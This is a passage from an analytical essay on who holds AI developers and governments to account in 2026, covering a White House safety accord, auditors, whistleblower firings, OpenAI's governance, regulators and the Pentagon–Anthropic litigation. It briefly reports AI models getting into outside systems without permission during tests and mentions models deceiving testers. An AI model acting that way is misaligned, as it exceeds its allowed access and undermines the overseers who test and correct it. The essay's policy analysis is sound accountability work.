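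Erickson, however, worried about a federal approval process based on the size of the model. A start-up with little revenue could fall under such a rule if it trained a large enough model, as it could have under the original RAISE Act. Hochul's switch to a revenue threshold made New York's law weaker but less likely to keep out new competitors.

The joint slowdown is harder to judge. If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, a rival four months behind would soon overtake them, so the plan works only if it covers the other leading developers too. A company that sincerely feared a disaster would ask for this, as Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies in a race suggests, but so would a company that wanted to stay ahead. The details of the plan would be better evidence of a company's motive than the request itself. A safety limit could let companies behind the frontier continue until they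 reached that limit, while a cartel would want to stop them where they were.

As of December 2026, no American law requires a licence to train a large model, so the critics' charge that regulatory capture will keep out new developers is still a prediction. The FRONTIER Act would set lighter duties for smaller developers. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". If Congress dropped the lighter duties at a large developer's request, the critics would have a much better case.

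## Who holds AI companies and governments to account

There is no federal law on examining AI models before release, so for now the public relies on voluntary promises, employees and directors who object from inside, and regulators and courts that apply general law. In Bovens's terms, these checks work if outsiders can learn what a company or government did, question it and impose consequences.

### The White House accord

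On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with Elon Musk for xAI, which SpaceX owns, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, before the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

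The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

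Several layers of oversight are much safer than one only if they don't tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the internal team, the auditor and the board committee would each miss a dangerous fault 30% of the time. If they worked independently, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But if the auditor and the board committee saw only what the internal team wrote down, they would miss everything the team missed, and a dangerous fault would get past all three 30% of the time. The FAA had a similar problem when it relied on Boeing to identify the dangers of the 737 MAX.

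In *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, TechSpot found no mention of any penalty for a company that breaks the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

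The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
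| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hired an auditor on 31 December would meet its own deadline even if it released three more models before the auditor reported.

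The best argument for the accord is its speed. Its first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, while the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and Congress has not passed any of the safety bills before it. The text also says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this. If Congress did act, the companies would already have auditors and some experience of what works. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

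But the accord also has the companies meet regularly to write safety standards. A law that copied those standards would give legal force to rules the industry had drafted for itself. The accord might also make a law less likely, because legislators who want to wait can now say the companies are dealing with the problem.

It is too early to tell whether this check works, because none of the deadlines has passed. It would be a good sign if a company published an auditor's criticism or delayed a release because of one.

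### Who picks and pays the auditors

According to the White House's statement, the companies will "hire" their auditors. TechSpot interprets the accord to mean that the companies can choose any auditor they like and don't have to publish the findings.

This freedom matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and any given auditor would overlook it with probability *q*. If the company can sound out *n* auditors before choosing one, the chance that at least one of them would pass the model is

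1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 20% and five auditors to choose from, this is about 67%. A company wouldn't pay for five full audits, but it can ask the auditors about their methods and pick the one least likely to find anything. Payment makes the problem worse because very few companies train frontier models, so an auditor that upset one of them could lose a large part of its business.

Companies on American stock exchanges also choose and pay their financial auditors. But after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a public board that inspects those auditors and can punish them. AI auditors have no such supervisor. Desai (2026), who heads the auditing firm Schellman, calls this a giant loophole in *Schellman CEO* and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor similarly argues that without rules,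 careful firms will lose customers to careless ones. Both writers work for companies that sell audits and would probably gain from rules that favoured established firms. Their argument is still sound, and it is much like the worry about lenient private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

People also disagree about which evaluators are independent enough. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have funded much of the research on AI catastrophe. Ordinary auditing firms don't have those ties, but they may know much less about how a frontier model can deceive its testers.

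The government could choose the auditors and pay them from a fee on all the companies. That would stop companies from shopping around for an auditor, but it would make the government's independence more important. The Commerce Department has a centre for AI safety that is supposed to be independent. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, PBS News, 2026). A White House that wanted to help one developer or punish another could use this arrangement to influence the centre's tests.

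### Warnings from inside OpenAI

Employees usually learn about a dangerous model before anyone else. On the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, internal warnings failed as a check on the company because staff could not make it act on them.

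Ten days later, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

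Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company has good reasons to guard information that could help someone steal a model, and an employee might break a sensible rule with good intentions. But even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals can make other employees less willing to speak. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A colleague who doesn't know exactly what the researchers did wrong may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible.

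The case exposes a gap in the law. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers who can address them, but not those who report to an outside evaluator such as METR. Outside auditors under the accord will also need to speak frankly with such employees, and the accord doesn't protect employees who talk to them. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell an evaluator. It is still unclear whether OpenAI punished legitimate safety work, and no outside body has yet examined the evidence.

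### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so state attorneys general, who supervise charities, had unusual power over it. Before it could restructure, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, the company gave up a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

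The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
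- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can require changes, including a halt to a model's release.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, though the chair may attend its meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about major changes to its governance.

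The attorneys general made OpenAI, a powerful company, change its plans without a new law. This check worked partly because OpenAI needed something from them. They have no similar leverage over Meta or Google, which were never charities.

It is less clear how well the conditions protect the public. At first the two boards had nearly the same members, so most of the foundation's directors were supervising themselves. Delaware required only that at least two of the foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, stay off the company's board, and it allowed a year to arrange this. The announced conditions also didn't require the committee to publish its decisions. The committee had the power to stop a release when the incidents of 2026 happened, but we can't conclude that it did nothing, because outsiders don't know how many releases it delayed or changed.

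### A limit drafted by the developers

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

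Any such limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the words that actually come next in a test passage of *n* words, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would prohibit a company from going below a set perplexity until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

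Perplexity takes little computation and gives companies a single number to compare. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. For example, a company could stop improving a model's text prediction just above the perplexity limit, then, while still complying, use reinforcement learning to make it far better at breaking into computers.

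Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. This is a useful check, because a rival had the expertise to find the weaknesses in OpenAI's proposal within days, which few government agencies could have done. But both companies have a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, and a measure that suited them both could still be bad for everyone else.

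People interviewed by Wei and colleagues described how companies' own safety policies can become the starting point for regulation. Pachocki's measure could also become a starting point if legislators adopted it before anyone outside the industry had proposed another. The limits are still only an idea, and the companies haven't agreed on who would do the measuring or what would happen to a company that exceeded them.

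### Federal investigators and state lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can force a company to answer, which the accord's auditors can't. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. According to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026), each is more than 50 pages long, and the FTC is asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. It also plans to make top executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

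The investigation concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved a model, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. The accord's promises could therefore have legal consequences even though the accord has no penalties of its own. But the FTC would have trouble acting against a company that made no promises, and consumer law doesn't require anyone to test a model for catastrophic risks before releasing it.

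The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies should not release AI systems that aren't safe. He is also one of the leaders of the White House task force, so he helps manage the companies' voluntary promises while investigating two of the companies that made them. This gives him more leverage over them, but an FTC case could also embarrass the White House by showing that its accord wasn't working. The FTC has also been less independent since President Trump removed its two Democratic members in March 2025. Its investigation has made the companies answerable to the FTC, but it is not yet clear whether they will face any consequences.

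State attorneys general don't answer to the president. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, and Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They claim the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

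These suits fit Dickinson's argument that courts can apply existing laws to AI. Because the states are suing, the cases don't depend on individual victims hiring lawyers. But courts act after the harm and need an identifiable victim, such as a child whose family can show a judge what a chatbot told the child. Nobody can sue a careless company over a catastrophe it narrowly avoided. As of early December, the states' cases are undecided.

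### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments that supervise AI companies can also misuse their power over them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

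The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic said the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

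Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the constitutional right to free speech, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. It later dropped that claim, because Anthropic has no access to the model once the Pentagon has installed it, and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future update.

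Lin thought this was a pretext. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract. Hegseth's threat to declare the company essential to national security also made little sense if it was a danger to national security. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to stop buying from Anthropic.

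A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case involving a 2018 law that lets agencies keep risky suppliers out of their systems. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude created a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, the same two judges had stressed that AI models are unpredictable and that the government didn't trust Anthropic, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

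Both courts accepted that nobody can fully inspect a model like Claude. The majority in Washington concluded that the government's trust in the supplier was therefore a legitimate security question. A month earlier, Lin had found that Anthropic's models were no riskier in this respect than any other company's, and that the Pentagon's only special reason to distrust Anthropic was its public criticism. Lin's argument about motive is more convincing, because the email and the contradictory threats are hard to explain otherwise. But the majority has the better case for letting the Pentagon judge military risks, since it knows more about weapons than judges do.

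Supporters of the Pentagon also argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over its lawful uses. But Amodei told the Pentagon that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Until Congress updates the law, a contract may be one of the few limits on such surveillance.

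The contract was a weak limit on the Pentagon even before the dispute. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the restrictions technically, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word. Competition weakened Anthropic's position further, because a company that refuses a government's demand may lose the work to one that accepts. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

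The two rulings can both stand, because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling prevents it from ordering contractors to give up all other business with Anthropic. So the courts stopped the broadest punishment, and to that extent the check worked. The rest is undecided, and in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

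The dispute may influence companies that never go to court. Employees of OpenAI and Google, several technology trade associations and 149 former judges filed or joined briefs in the case, so people well beyond Anthropic evidently saw a threat. Michael, who called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies. Anthropic therefore deals with a body that includes him when it discusses its safety promises with the government.

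### Officials with money in AI

An official who owns part of an AI company can gain from weak regulation without anyone lobbying them. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own investments. But whoever appointed the official can waive this rule if they decide the investment is too small to affect the official's integrity.

The best-known case is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while still working at the investment firm Craft Ventures. In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with AI ties. The White House had given him waivers. The newspaper reported that the public filings omitted the value of his remaining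 investments and the dates he sold the others.

Sacks rejected the article, and a spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. She said he had followed the ethics rules, sold the investments that government ethics officials told him to sell, and lost money by taking the job.

The number of investments is a poor measure of how much Sacks stood to gain. Almost every technology company now uses AI, and a hundred tiny stakes may be worth less than one large one. Sacks may also have favoured light regulation out of conviction, as many investors do. Carpenter and Moss would treat the investments as a motive, but a motive isn't enough to prove capture. Still, outsiders would need to know the value of the stakes to judge the conflict, and the public filings left it out.

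The ethics rules made Sacks disclose investments and sell some of them. But the White House decided whether its own adviser had a conflict, so the public got no independent judgement. Congress could require an outside ethics office to approve conflict-of-interest waivers and publish the value of the investments an official keeps.

Past jobs are harder to regulate than financial interests. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the AI task force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped fund Leading the Future. Someone who has funded technology companies may be better at noticing when one is bluffing. But such a job can leave an official with the industry's outlook, the cultural capture that Kwak described, and selling shares doesn't change that outlook.
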